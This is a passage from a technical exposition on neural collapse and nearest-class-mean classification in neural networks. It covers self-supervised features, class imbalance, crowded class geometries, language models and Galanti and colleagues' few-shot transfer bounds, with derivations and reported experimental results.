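The difference between the two ratios matters most for self-supervised training, in which the network learns from a task built from the images themselves, without class labels. SimCLR trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of an image and dissimilar features to different images. VICReg also matches altered copies, but adds terms that stop the features from losing their variance. A masked autoencoder (MAE) reconstructs an image from a quarter of its patches, and DINOv2 trains the network to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself.

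None of these tasks involves classes, so a small total variance within a class isn't a training goal. The argument for collapse in the free-feature model doesn't apply either, because it relies on all images of a class having the same target. Yet the features work well with the NCM rule. To find out why, Luthra and colleagues trained networks with the four methods for 1,000 epochs on a full-resolution version of Mini-ImageNet. They used the class labels only to measure the two ratios during training.

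The directional CDNV fell from about 0.5–2 at the start to about 0.03–0.125 at the end. The ordinary CDNV fell only modestly, and at times it rose. The pattern was the same on training and test images, and it held when the 100 classes were grouped into ten broader categories such as birds, dogs and marine life. The variance of the features along the line between two class means collapsed quickly, while the rest of the variance stayed large.

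We can use the final values to roughly estimate the error with many labelled examples. If the features are normally distributed, a directional CDNV of 0.125 gives a two-class error of about 8%, and 0.03 gives about 0.2%. But the reported figures are averages over pairs of classes, and a few difficult pairs can account for most of the errors. With few examples, the large ordinary CDNV still affects the error, by an amount that depends on how many directions the remaining variance fills.

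Luthra and colleagues also tested the bound on pretrained networks, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with their captions. For each network, they drew random pairs of Mini-ImageNet classes, estimated the means from $n$ images of each class and measured the error on test images. They repeated this five times for each $n$. The bound followed the shape of the measured error as $n$ grew. It fell below 50% at moderate $n$, while the earlier bound stayed above 50%. Random guessing between two classes has an error of 50%, so the guarantee is still weak.

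These experiments show that training without labels can organise the classes in the training images, but they don't settle whether the same happens for unfamiliar classes. The Mini-ImageNet classes all come from ImageNet, and the image-only networks had trained on ImageNet without its labels, so they had already seen many pictures of the classes in the test tasks. Luthra and colleagues also observe that the methods reduce variance along these particular lines, but they do not derive this result, and the measurements don't explain it.

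### Why useful features can have a large CDNV

A large total variance is useful when the same features have to support many different labellings. Suppose that images differ in nine independent yes-or-no attributes, such as colour, shape or background, and that the features give each attribute its own direction, at right angles to the others, with the same gap between yes and no. If the images are classified by one attribute, the gap between the class means lies entirely along that attribute's direction. The features don't vary in that direction within a class, so the directional CDNV is zero. The other eight attributes still vary within each class, and each contributes a variance of a quarter of the squared gap, so the CDNV is $8/4=2$. When the means are known, these features classify perfectly under all nine labellings, and lowering the CDNV for one labelling would require shrinking the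 directions that the others need.

One labelled example of each class is not enough here, because you can't tell from them which attribute matters. The two labelled images usually differ in several other attributes too, and a new image may match the wrong one on more attributes. Counting the combinations gives an error of 31%, with ties broken at random. With more examples, the other attributes average out and the error falls towards zero.

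Luthra and colleagues prove a converse. If two labellings are independent and the directional CDNV is small for both, their lines must be nearly at right angles. For two labellings with two equally common classes each and the same gap, the reason is short. Suppose that the colour line and the shape line meet at an angle $\theta$. Within each colour, images of different shapes would then sit $d\cos\theta$ apart along the colour line on average, which adds at least $d^2\cos^2\theta/4$ to the average variance along it. The directional CDNV for colour is therefore at least $\cos^2\theta/4$ for at least one of the colours, and so

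$$|\cos\theta|\le2\sqrt{\tilde V},$$

where $\tilde V$ is the larger of the two colours' values. If that value is 0.01, the cosine is at most 0.2 and the lines are at least 78 degrees apart. The general theorem allows any number of classes and unequal gaps.

They checked this on synthetic 64×64-pixel images in which colour, background style, shape and size varied independently. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on these images with self-supervised methods. Before training, the lines for different properties overlapped substantially. During training, the median cosine between them fell quickly and settled near zero, for all the properties at once. Real photographs rarely have independent properties. A photograph of a fish, for example, usually has a watery background. The theorem does not apply to labellings that are correlated in this way, and features can use the same direction for both.

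## When the symmetric pattern does not form

The simplex pattern is the best arrangement of class means when all classes have the same number of examples, the features have at least $C-1$ dimensions, and the training targets treat every class alike. Many real tasks fail to meet at least one of these conditions. In the free-feature model, each class usually still shrinks to a point, because the argument for this shrinking works for any head. But the points are arranged differently, which changes how well the NCM rule works.

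### Unequal class sizes

Most collections of photographs have many images of some classes and few of others. Fang and colleagues studied a simple case in which every frequent class has the same large number of images and every rare class has the same small number. As the ratio between the two numbers grows, the head's weight vectors for the rare classes turn towards each other. Above a certain ratio they become identical, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. For any image, the head then gives all the rare classes the same probability.

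Weight decay causes the merger, and we can calculate when it happens in the free-feature model with the penalties $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$. Suppose that two rare classes, each with $n_r$ of the $N$ training images, share one weight vector and one class mean. To separate them, pick a feature direction that nothing uses yet. Move the two weight vectors apart along it by $\pm a$ and the two classes' features by $\pm b$. Each rare image's score for its own class rises by $ab$, and its score for the other rare class falls by $ab$. Since the two classes started with equal probabilities, a small move lowers the loss on each of these images by about $ab$, and so lowers the average loss by $2n_r ab/N$. The penalty rises by

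$$\lambda_W a^2+\lambda_H n_r b^2\ \ge\ 2ab\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H n_r},$$

with equality for the best ratio of $a$ to $b$. Separating the classes is therefore worthwhile only if

$$n_r> N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H .$$

When all classes are the same size, this is the earlier threshold, below which all features and weights stay at zero. With five frequent classes of 5,000 images each, five rare classes, and $\lambda_W=5\times10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_H=10^{-5}$ as in the earlier example, the threshold is about 3.1 images, so rare classes with four images stay separate and those with three merge.

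Fang and colleagues' theorem and measurements are about the head's weights, but in the model the class means merge too. If two classes have the same weight vector, the loss of an image from either class is the same function of its features, so both classes have the same best feature vector. The NCM rule therefore can't tell the two classes apart any better than the head can.

Fang and colleagues found the same merging of weights in VGG and ResNet networks trained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. In one FashionMNIST experiment, they used five frequent and five rare classes, with six training images of each rare class and 1,000 times as many of each frequent class. A VGG network classified 20.3% of the rare classes' test images correctly, and repeating the rare images during training raised this to 57.2%. Repetition raised a ResNet's accuracy on the rare classes from 34.3% to 53.5%. These are the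 results for the best of four repetition rates, judged by test accuracy. Repeating the images 1,000 times, which would balance the classes exactly, was never the best.

Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, worked out what happens when weight decay is so weak that the network still classifies every training image correctly. In the limit of vanishing weight decay, the scores stay perfectly symmetric: up to a common scale, every image scores $1-1/C$ for its own class and $-1/C$ for each of the others. The weights and the class means behind those scores do not. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of class sizes and $P=I-\tfrac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ the matrix that subtracts the average. Their result is equivalent to

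$$WW^\top = (PDP)^{1/2},\qquad M^\top M=\big((PDP)^{1/2}\big)^{\dagger},$$

where the rows of $W$ are the weight vectors and the columns of $M$ are the class means. With equal class sizes both matrices are multiples of $P$, which gives the simplex pattern. With unequal sizes, one matrix is the pseudo-inverse of the other, so wherever the weights are long the means are short.

In an example with four classes, two have 100 images each and two have one image each. The square root multiplies the difference between the two frequent classes by 10, the difference between the two rare classes by 1, and the difference between the frequent and rare groups by $\sqrt{50.5}\approx7.1$. The table shows the resulting geometry. If the classes were equal in size, every cosine in it would be $-0.33$.

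| | The two frequent classes | The two rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between their weight vectors | −0.48 | 0.56 |
| Cosine between their class means | −0.17 | −0.87 |
| Length of each class mean | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Distance between the two means | 0.45 | 1.41 |

The rare classes' weights move together, as in minority collapse, but their means move apart until they are nearly opposite. The feature penalty is summed over images, so features of the same length add 100 times as much to it for a frequent class as for a rare one. The best solution therefore separates the frequent classes mainly with long weights and the rare classes mainly with long features. Whether the rare means merge or spread depends on the strength of the weight decay for the given class sizes.

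The head and the NCM rule now disagree on some inputs. Each rare class's weight vector is 47 degrees away from its class mean, and the head's boundary between a frequent and a rare class is tilted by the same angle from the NCM boundary. Both rules classify the class means correctly, but each mean lies 0.42 from the NCM boundary and 0.28 from the head's. If new images of all classes scattered equally in all directions, the NCM rule would make fewer errors between frequent and rare classes. But in practice the rare classes probably scatter more, because the network has seen few examples of them.

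Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet and a 13-layer VGG on three small image datasets with imbalance ratios of up to 100. Both networks moved closer to this geometry than to the simplex pattern. The match was worse at the highest ratio. It was also worse for the class means than for the weights, so the evidence is weaker for the vectors that the NCM rule uses.

### More classes than the features have room for

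The simplex pattern takes up $C-1$ dimensions, so it cannot form in a $p$-dimensional feature space when $C>p+1$. In a plane, for example, three arrows can point 120° apart, but a fourth has to go between two of them.

Slightly exceeding the limit does little harm. In $p$ dimensions, at most $p+1$ vectors can all be more than 90 degrees apart, but up to $2p$ can be at least 90 degrees apart, such as the vectors pointing in both directions along each coordinate axis. A network with 512 features and 1,000 classes can therefore keep the closest pair of means 90 degrees apart, compared with 90.06 degrees in the simplex pattern, which is impossible here. Crowding becomes serious when there are many times more classes than dimensions. For example, if ten class means lie on a circle of radius one, the closest pair is at most 0.62 apart, compared with 1.49 in a simplex pattern.

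Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, analysed gradient descent in the free-feature model for any number of equal-sized classes. Under some conditions on the step sizes and penalties, each class still collapses to a point and the weights still align with the class means. As weight decay vanishes, the weights approach the arrangement that solves

$$\min_{\|w_1\|=\dots=\|w_C\|}\ \max_{c\neq c'}\ w_c^\top w_{c'},$$

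which pushes the closest pair as far apart as possible. This fits an earlier result by Lu and Steinerberger that the class vectors spread evenly over a sphere as the number of classes grows to infinity.

Gao and colleagues call the solution a Grassmannian frame, but the usual definition of that term, which they also give, minimises the largest *absolute* cosine. That definition treats opposite vectors as identical, although they are ideal for classification. For four classes in a plane, it gives vectors at 45-degree steps, and the closest pair is 0.77 apart. The formula above gives the corners of a square, where the closest pair is 1.41 apart.

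The means still have equal lengths, so the head and the NCM rule still agree at the end of training. But the pairs of classes are no longer interchangeable. In the square, each class has two neighbours and one opposite, and it may matter whether cats sit next to dogs or next to lorries. Gao and colleagues trained networks whose classes occupied different positions in the same arrangement, or whose whole arrangement pointed in a different direction. All of them did equally well on the training set, but their test accuracy differed considerably. The effect of direction is harder to explain than the effect of position, because rotating all the means leaves every distance unchanged, and they leave that question open.

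### Targets other than one-hot labels

The squared loss normally uses one-hot labels (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest). Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, proved that in the free-feature model with balanced classes, the features collapse to their class means whichever target vector each class is given.

The alignment between the head's weights and the class means breaks more easily. Rotating all the target vectors rotates the weights by the same amount but leaves the best features unchanged, so the weights no longer point along the means. Massion and colleagues proved that, for balanced classes, a weaker alignment always holds, in which the weights match the means up to a common scale and a rotation or reflection. Rotating the targets doesn't affect the NCM rule, which uses only the features.

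Researchers do not yet know which targets produce the simplex pattern. Massion and colleagues conjecture that, with balanced classes, only one-hot labels produce it, possibly shifted by a common vector, rotated or rescaled. This family includes label smoothing, which slightly lowers the 1 and slightly raises the 0s. Other researchers have seen the pattern with label smoothing and the cross-entropy loss, but no one has proved that it forms with label smoothing and the squared loss.

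Ordered classes show how different the geometry can be. Suppose that reviews have one to five stars and the network predicts the number of stars $t$ directly. The head is then a single weight vector $w$ with a bias, and the best bias subtracts the average target, which leaves $-2,-1,0,1,2$. For a given $w$, the best features for target $t$ in the free-feature model are

$$h=\frac{t}{\|w\|^2+N\lambda_H}\,w .$$

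The class means lie on a line, evenly spaced and in order of star rating. If their average squared length is 1, neighbouring means are 0.71 apart, compared with 1.58 for five classes in a simplex pattern. The NCM rule therefore confuses neighbouring ratings more easily, but it rarely mistakes one star for five.

The head and the NCM rule also differ slightly here, because weight decay shrinks the outputs. If it shrinks them by 10%, the four-star and five-star means produce outputs of 0.9 and 1.8. An input that produces 1.4 is closer to the four-star target of 1 than to the five-star target of 2, so the head gives it four stars. But it is closer to the five-star mean, so the NCM rule gives it five.

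### Next-word prediction

A language model that predicts the next word is a classifier. Its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words, and its features are the vector it computes from the preceding text. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for neural collapse in this setting, where nearly every condition for it fails. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger language models. It contains 29,233 different tokens, but their networks had only 64 to 1,024 features. Tokens appeared 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000, and the models trained for only one to ten epochs.

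Over half of the sequences also begin with "Once upon a time", but only about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The network computes the same feature vector for that opening every time, so the vector belongs to several classes, and those classes cannot all collapse to separate points.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with up to 12 layers and up to 205 million parameters. Larger and longer-trained models had less within-class spread relative to the distances between means, and their means were distributed more evenly over a sphere. The head's weights did not become better aligned with the means as the models grew. Even so, the head and the NCM rule chose the same token far more often than chance, and agreement generally rose with size and training.

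Part of the fall in Wu and Papyan's measure may come from the scale of the features alone. They divided the CDNV again by the squared distance between the means, to give more weight to pairs of tokens that are close together. Doubling every feature therefore cuts their measure to a quarter without changing any NCM decision, and their class means grew longer with width and training.

Larger models predict better anyway, so these trends don't show whether the geometry itself matters. To separate geometry from model size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data, and correlated each measure with the loss on new text.

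| Measure | Share of the variation in loss it accounts for ($R^2$) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the head and the NCM rule | 0.49 | 0.0001 |
| Even spread of the means over a sphere | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of weights and means | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Equal angles between means | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Within-class spread | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of means | 0.03 | 0.49 |

Because there were seven such tests, the results with p-values of 0.03 and 0.049 could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the link with NCM agreement is much stronger, but it comes from a two-layer model trained for one epoch, and a correlation cannot show that more agreement would improve the predictions.

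### Class means in large pretrained models

Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, tested class means in 36 pretrained models, including much larger language models. The image models recognised the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the audio models recognised 310 kinds of sound. The language models predicted one of 320 common content words in TinyStories, with forms such as "say" and "said" counted as one word. Some language models, such as BERT, fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides, and the others predict the next word. The word task is far easier than choosing from a full vocabulary because it leaves out rare words and grammatical words such as "the".

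They standardised each feature, scaled every class mean to length one, and chose the class whose scaled mean had the largest inner product with the input's features. This rule differs slightly from the NCM rule, but the two match when the class means have equal lengths. They also trained a max-margin linear head on 90% of the data and compared it with the class-mean rule on the remaining 10%.

| Kind of model | Number of models | Average accuracy with class means | Range | Average advantage of the trained head (points) |
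|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 15 | 81.2% | 70.6–94.3% | 4.7 |
| Sounds | 3 | 61.3% | 58.3–62.8% | 8.8 |
| Hidden word | 4 | 71.5% | 64.9–76.7% | 12.1 |
| Next word | 14 | 52.2% | 40.6–56.7% | 6.3 |

Nearest-class-mean classification compares best with the trained head in networks trained with class labels. It was 0.1 points more accurate than the head for a ConvNeXt and 1.6 points less accurate for a 50-layer ResNet, both trained to classify ImageNet, and 0.5 points more accurate for a vision transformer trained on a larger set of ImageNet classes. For the smallest DINOv3 model, which was trained without labels, it was 10.0 points less accurate. Neural collapse would lead us to expect this, since only training with labels pushes the head towards the class means. The ConvNeXt's 94.3% is the highest accuracy in the study, but that network had already been trained on these images.

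To find the source of the errors, Avidan and colleagues then applied a random rotation to each class's deviations around its mean, which leaves the means and the total spread unchanged. In the largest DINOv3 model, which has 4,096 features, this raised the accuracy of classification by class means from 85.5% to 100%. The spread in this model therefore causes errors only because part of it points along the directions of the class's own mean and a few rival means. The same test raised accuracy to at least 99.9% in every model they list.

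Each class has only a few strong competitors, and they usually make sense. For the leopard they include the snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah. For the flute they include the oboe and also the stage, which often appears in flute photographs. On average, about 14 classes included the strongest competitor for 90% of a class's images. In the simplex pattern, by contrast, every other class is an equally strong competitor.

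To see which quantities matter, scale the features so that the class's own mean has length one. An input's score for its own class is then 1 plus a deviation, and its score for a rival is $g$ plus a deviation, where $g$ is the cosine between the two means. If the difference between the two deviations is normal with standard deviation $\tau$, the rival wins with probability

$$H\!\left(\frac{1-g}{\tau}\right).$$

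When the two means have equal lengths, $(1-g)/\tau$ equals $1/(2\sqrt{\tilde V})$, the distance to the boundary given by the directional CDNV. Avidan and colleagues combine 20 rivals per class in a formula of this kind. Without correction, the formula predicted an average accuracy of 73.4%, compared with a measured 67.2%, because real deviations have more extreme values than a normal distribution. After they enlarged the spread by one fitted factor per model, the predicted and measured accuracies of individual classes had a correlation of about 0.95.

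The table below applies the two-class formula to the average geometry reported for the smallest and largest models in two families, DINOv3 for images and Qwen3 for next-word prediction. The spread is the typical distance of an input from its class mean, divided by the length of that mean. The last three geometry columns refer to each class's strongest rival, the class along whose mean it varies most.

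| Model | Spread | $g$ | $\tau$ | $(1-g)/\tau$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, smallest | 1.68 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 1.5 | 70.6% |
| DINOv3, largest | 1.50 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 85.5% |
| Qwen3, smallest | 1.98 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 40.6% |
| Qwen3, largest | 2.20 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.2 | 56.6% |

These estimates are rough because averaging over classes hides large differences between them. Still, they show that total spread is a poor guide to accuracy, because the largest Qwen3 model has more spread than the smallest and is far more accurate.

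These results also cast doubt on Avidan and colleagues' conclusion that overlap between the class means matters little. They based it on a test in which they rotated whole classes, including the means, and found hardly any further change in accuracy. But they had already randomised the deviations, which removed the errors that the overlap could make worse. In the table, $\tau$ rises from the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model, so the whole gain comes from the rival means moving apart.

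In the image models, the final layer gave the best or nearly the best accuracy, but in the next-word models the best layer was one to three layers before the end. The classes in the largest Qwen3 model were slightly tighter at the final layer than three layers before the end, but accuracy fell from 56.6% to 47.0%. The last layers increased the variation along the mean of the strongest rival class.

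## Whether classes never seen in training form tight clusters too

The explanations of collapse so far cover only the source classes and don't explain where a network puts images of an unfamiliar class. Yet the NCM rule worked well on the 1,000 new ImageNet classes that Sorscher and colleagues tested.

Galanti and colleagues proposed a reason in 2021 and revised the argument in 2022. They treat the source classes as a sample of all the classes the network might be given, much as training images are a sample of all the images of a class. A network that forms tight clusters for many sampled classes should then, on average, do so for other classes from the same population.

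### Classes as random draws from a population

Ordinary learning theory assumes that training and test images are independent draws from one distribution. If a network does well on many training images, and is not flexible enough to have memorised them, it will probably do well on new ones. Galanti explains that the transfer theory applies this idea to whole classes, each of which is a distribution over images. The $C$ source classes are drawn at random from a large, unknown population of classes, and the $k$ target classes are drawn independently from the same population.

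The goal is to bound $\mathcal E$, the expected error of the NCM rule over random target tasks. It depends only on the feature map, which training fixes before the target task is known.

Standard benchmarks nearly meet the assumption, because their designers take one list of classes and set some aside for testing. CIFAR-FS, for example, divides the classes of CIFAR100 at random. Practical tasks can violate the assumption, as when a hospital uses a network trained on ImageNet to classify images of cells, and the target classes are unlike any of the source classes.

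The mushroom example from the beginning violates this assumption in a less obvious way. Even if mushroom species belong to the population, five independent draws would usually give something like a mushroom, a lorry, a flute, a leopard and an oak. The theory bounds the average error over such mixed tasks, so a task of five similar mushrooms can have a much higher error without contradicting it.

### From new classes back to the training images

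We cannot measure $\mathcal E$ until we know the target classes, so the proof replaces it, step by step, with a quantity we can compute from the source training images.

It begins by reducing $k$ classes to pairs. As before, the error on a class is at most the sum of its two-class error rates, and these are equal on average because all the classes come from the same population. So

$$\mathcal E\le(k-1)\times(\text{expected error on a random pair of new classes}).$$

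If the error on a random pair is 2%, the five-way error is at most 8%.

The next step of the proof uses the average error over pairs of source classes to estimate the expected error over pairs of new ones, which works because the source classes are random draws too. With 64 source classes there are 4,032 ordered pairs, but they are far from independent, since replacing one class changes 126 of them. The estimate is only about as good as an average of 64 independent observations, and the estimation error shrinks like $1/\sqrt C$, where $C$ is the number of source classes.

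This estimate is also too optimistic, because training chose the feature map to separate exactly these classes. To allow for that, Galanti and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all networks of a given complexity at once. The proof needs a loss that changes gradually when the features shift a little, whereas an error count jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. Let $r$ be the distance from an input to its own estimated class mean minus its distance to the other one. The soft-margin loss with width $\gamma$ is

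$$\ell_\gamma(r)=\begin{cases}0 & r<-\gamma\\ 1+r/\gamma & -\gamma\le r\le0\\ 1 & r>0.\end{cases}$$

With $\gamma=1$, an input that is 4 away from its own mean and 6 away from the other has a loss of 0. If the other mean is only 4.3 away, the rule still classifies the input correctly, but the loss is 0.7. The loss is never smaller than the error count, so any upper bound on the loss is also an upper bound on the error. A wider margin makes the loss change more slowly, which reduces the bound's allowance for the choice of network, but it also penalises more correctly classified inputs.

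The average over source pairs is defined over all possible images of the source classes, but we have only $m$ images per class. The proof therefore simulates few-shot tasks within the training set, estimating each mean from $n$ random training images and classifying the others. The loss over all possible images is at most about four times the loss in these simulated tasks, plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. This step requires $n\le\sqrt m$, so it covers up to 24 shots on Mini-ImageNet, which has 600 images per class.

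What remains is the soft-margin loss on pairs of training clusters, and the CDNV limits that. If the margin is at most a tenth of the distance between the two means, the loss for class $i$ against class $j$ is at most

$$12\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)V_{ij}+\frac{100}{n}\,(V_{ij}+V_{ji}),$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the CDNV of class $i$ relative to class $j$. This is the same kind of argument as the one that gave $4V$ for known means, with larger constants to cover the margin and the errors in the estimated means. The margin doubles once in the passage from new to source classes and again in the passage to training images. Galanti and colleagues therefore start it at a fortieth of the smallest distance between source means.

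### The terms of the bound

Without constants and logarithms, the steps combine into the bound that Galanti gives as the shape of the theorem:

$$\mathcal E\ \lesssim\ (k-1)\,\bar V+\frac{(k-1)\,\alpha B}{\Lambda}\left(\frac{n^2}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt C}\right).$$

It holds with high probability over the draw of the source classes and their images.

$\bar V$ is the average CDNV over all ordered pairs of source classes, measured on the training images, so collapse during training directly reduces it. The factor $k-1$ comes from reducing the $k$-way problem to pairs of classes. It multiplies the rest of the bound, so the bound for a 20-way task is nearly five times that for a five-way task.

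The term with $1/\sqrt C$ accounts for generalizing to new classes. Quadrupling the number of source classes halves it, but adding images of the same classes doesn't change it, because even a million photographs of ten classes provide only ten draws from the population of classes. The term with $n^2/\sqrt m$ accounts for generalizing from the training images to all images of the source classes. It grows with the number of labelled examples in the target task, which makes no sense for few-shot learning, since more examples should help by improving the estimates of the means. Galanti and colleagues think this growth is probably an artefact of their proof.

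$B$ is the largest length of an input vector, and $\alpha$ is a measure of the network's complexity, calculated from its weights, such that no feature vector is longer than $\alpha B$. $\Lambda$ is the smallest distance between the means of any two source classes. The bound depends on these quantities only through the ratio $\alpha B/\Lambda$, so multiplying all the features by ten does not improve it. A network that memorised its training set could have $\bar V=0$, but it would probably need large weights to send similar images to distant points. Its $\alpha$ would then be large relative to $\Lambda$, and so would the bound on its error on new classes. The theorem therefore guarantees a low error on new classes only if the source clusters are tight and the network has limited complexity and was trained on many classes.

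### Why the 2021 version broke down

Galanti and colleagues' 2021 argument used the CDNV throughout. They first showed that if two source classes have a small CDNV on their training images, they probably have a small one on new images. Suppose the errors in the two estimated means add up to 10% of the distance between the true means, and the error in the variance is 1% of the squared distance. A training CDNV of 0.02 then becomes at most $(0.02+0.01)\times1.1^2\approx0.036$ on new images. Both errors shrink like $1/\sqrt m$.

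This part of the argument works, but the extension to new classes has a problem because it uses the average CDNV over the whole population of classes. The CDNV has no upper limit, since it divides by the squared distance between two means, while an error rate can't exceed 1. For example, suppose one pair of classes in a thousand is almost indistinguishable, with a CDNV of a million, and all other pairs are perfectly separate. The average CDNV is then 1,000, although the average error on a pair is at most 0.1%.

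The average CDNV can be finite even if there are infinitely many classes and the features have limited length. Galanti and colleagues argued in 2022 that it must be infinite, because some means then lie arbitrarily close together. But if the means are spread smoothly over $p$ dimensions, the share of pairs closer than $r$ shrinks like $r^p$, while the CDNV of those pairs grows only like $1/r^2$. The average therefore stays finite in three or more dimensions, though it diverges when the means lie along a line.

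The 2021 bound also has a more serious problem. It divides by the smallest distance between any two class means, across the whole population and every network that training might have produced. If one of those networks gives every image the same features, this distance is zero and the bound is infinite, even when there are only a few classes and the trained network separates them well. Galanti, György and Hutter described their first analysis as relying on "several unrealistic assumptions" in the workshop paper *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transfer Learning via Neural Collapse* (2022).

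The new proof fixes this by changing the order of the steps. It carries the soft-margin loss, which never exceeds 1, from source classes to new ones, and brings in the CDNV only at the end, for the $C$ source classes. $\Lambda$ is now a distance that we can measure in the trained network. Two source labels for nearly the same thing can still make $\Lambda$ tiny and the bound useless, but we can detect this by measuring $\Lambda$.

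### How large the bound is

The 2022 paper presents the result as the first bound on transfer error that is non-vacuous in the few-shot setting, meaning that it actually limits the error. This is true in the sense that the bound goes to zero, even with only one or five labelled examples per new class, if $\bar V$ goes to zero, $\alpha B/\Lambda$ stays bounded, and $m$ and $C$ grow. That does not show that the bound is non-vacuous for actual networks.

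With the constants from the 2022 proof, the CDNV term is

$$(k-1)\,\frac{m}{m-n}\Big(48+\frac{848}{n}\Big)\bar V .$$

When $m$ is much larger than $n$, the factor in front of $\bar V$ is about 870 for five-way five-shot tasks, so this term alone is below 1 only if the average CDNV is under about 0.00115. For one-shot tasks the factor is 3,584 and the threshold is 0.00028.

Some networks may reach the five-shot threshold on their training images. In an exact simplex pattern, the CDNV is at least half of NC1. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto measured an NC1 of 0.0013 on CIFAR-100, so the CDNV there could be as low as 0.00065, which would make the first term about 0.6. On CIFAR-10 they measured an NC1 of 0.034, which would make the term at least 15.

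The other terms are far larger. With 64 source classes, the ratio $\alpha B/\Lambda$ is at least about 0.7, because no feature vector is longer than $\alpha B$ and 64 points in a ball can't all be further apart than the corners of a regular simplex inscribed in it. The ratio will usually be much larger in real networks, since $\alpha$ is a worst-case figure for the whole network. The table uses the lower bound of 0.7, with the 64 source classes and 600 images per class of Mini-ImageNet, five-way tasks, and a 28-layer network with 256 features.

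| Term | One-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| From training images to all images ($n^2/\sqrt m$) | about 31,000 | about 171,000 |
| From source classes to new classes ($1/\sqrt C$) | about 51,000 | about 51,000 |

The quantity being bounded cannot exceed 1, but the class term alone falls below 1 only with more than a trillion source classes. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be quite loose in practice and call them a "proof of concept". The theorem explains how collapse on many source classes can lead to transfer to new ones, but it cannot guarantee the accuracy of any network in use.

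They also prove two variants that give the CDNV less weight, one using the margin and one using the round clusters described earlier. The margin variant divides what remains of the CDNV term by $n^2$, but it also divides the complexity terms, which were already the largest, by the margin as a fraction of $\Lambda$. A margin of $\Lambda/10$ makes them ten times larger. The variant for round clusters leaves the complexity terms unchanged.

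Someone with a particular task usually wants an estimate of the error more than a guarantee. Bendou, Gripon and colleagues fit a Gaussian model to the features of a pretrained network and use the Gaussian parameters to predict the error of distance-based classifiers such as the NCM rule. They aim to avoid needing a validation set, which few-shot tasks rarely have.

### What happened as source classes were added

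In the 2022 paper, Galanti and colleagues tested the idea behind the bound rather than its size. They trained networks on 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 randomly chosen source classes, and measured the CDNV on the source training images, on other images of the source classes, and on the target classes. They used wide ResNets and similar networks without residual connections, trained them with SGD on randomly cropped images, and averaged the results over 20 random starts.

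The images came from four datasets. Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS each have 64 source classes and 20 target classes. FC-100 uses CIFAR100 images, as CIFAR-FS does, but divides the classes by theme, with 60 source classes from 12 broad categories and 20 target classes from four others. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, with 35 classes for training and 12 for testing.

The source clusters tightened during training, both on the training images and on new images of the same classes. With more source classes, the source clusters stayed looser because the task was harder, but the target clusters became tighter and five-shot accuracy rose. The network trained on five classes had the tightest source clusters but transferred worst. The bound can account for this, since a larger $C$ reduces the class term while $\bar V$ goes up.

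A plausible reason is that a network can separate five classes with a few cues, such as colour and background. Sixty classes make 1,770 pairs, and separating them all takes many more cues, some of which will also distinguish new classes. But each class brings its own images, so the networks with 60 source classes also trained on about twelve times as many images as those with five. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would fix the total number of images and vary only the number of classes.

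The target clusters remained loose. On every dataset except EMNIST, the CDNV of the target classes levelled off above 1, so the total variance within a class exceeded the squared distance to another class mean. At these values the new classes have not collapsed in any ordinary sense, so the 2021 claim by Galanti and colleagues that neural collapse generalises to new classes holds only for the trend.

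Such loose clusters need not hurt accuracy much. If two round clusters have a CDNV of 1 and spread evenly over 35 dimensions, about the number that new classes occupied in Sorscher and colleagues' ResNet, the NCM rule's error is about 1% with five examples per class and 8 or 9% with one. Galanti and colleagues tracked only the ordinary CDNV, so we can't tell from their measurements whether their target clusters spread over many directions. If they did, the error could be low even though the theory bounds it using the CDNV, which isn't small for the new classes.

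They also tracked the smallest distance between class means, because the bound divides by $\Lambda$. On CIFAR-FS, this distance tended to grow during training, and the smallest distance between target means tended to be larger with more source classes. This is limited support, since distances grow whenever the features get longer. The bound improves only if $\Lambda$ grows faster than $\alpha$, and the distances alone don't show whether it does.

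### The classifier and the choice of classes

Although the theory is about the NCM rule, Galanti and colleagues measured few-shot accuracy with ridge regression, a linear head fitted to the squared loss with a penalty on its weights. If the rows of $F$ are the features of the labelled examples and $Y$ holds their one-hot labels, its weights are

$$(F^\top F+\lambda I)^{-1}F^\top Y .$$

With a very large penalty $\lambda$, the inverse is close to $I/\lambda$, and each class's weight vector becomes proportional to the sum of its examples, and so to its estimated mean. The head then gives the same predictions as the NCM rule if the estimated means have equal lengths. With a smaller penalty, it gives less weight to directions in which the features vary a lot, as Webb and Lowe's head does. The accuracies are therefore related to those of the NCM rule, but they aren't a test of the bound, and the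 rule itself could have been less accurate. Sorscher and colleagues did use the NCM rule on new classes, so their experiment is a more direct test, though all their photographs came from ImageNet.

The table shows the best version of the networks from Galanti and colleagues' comparison with earlier methods, on five-way tasks.

| Dataset | 1-shot accuracy | 5-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 61.3% | 74.7% |
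| CIFAR-FS | 72.4% | 82.9% |
| FC-100 | 45.8% | 56.9% |

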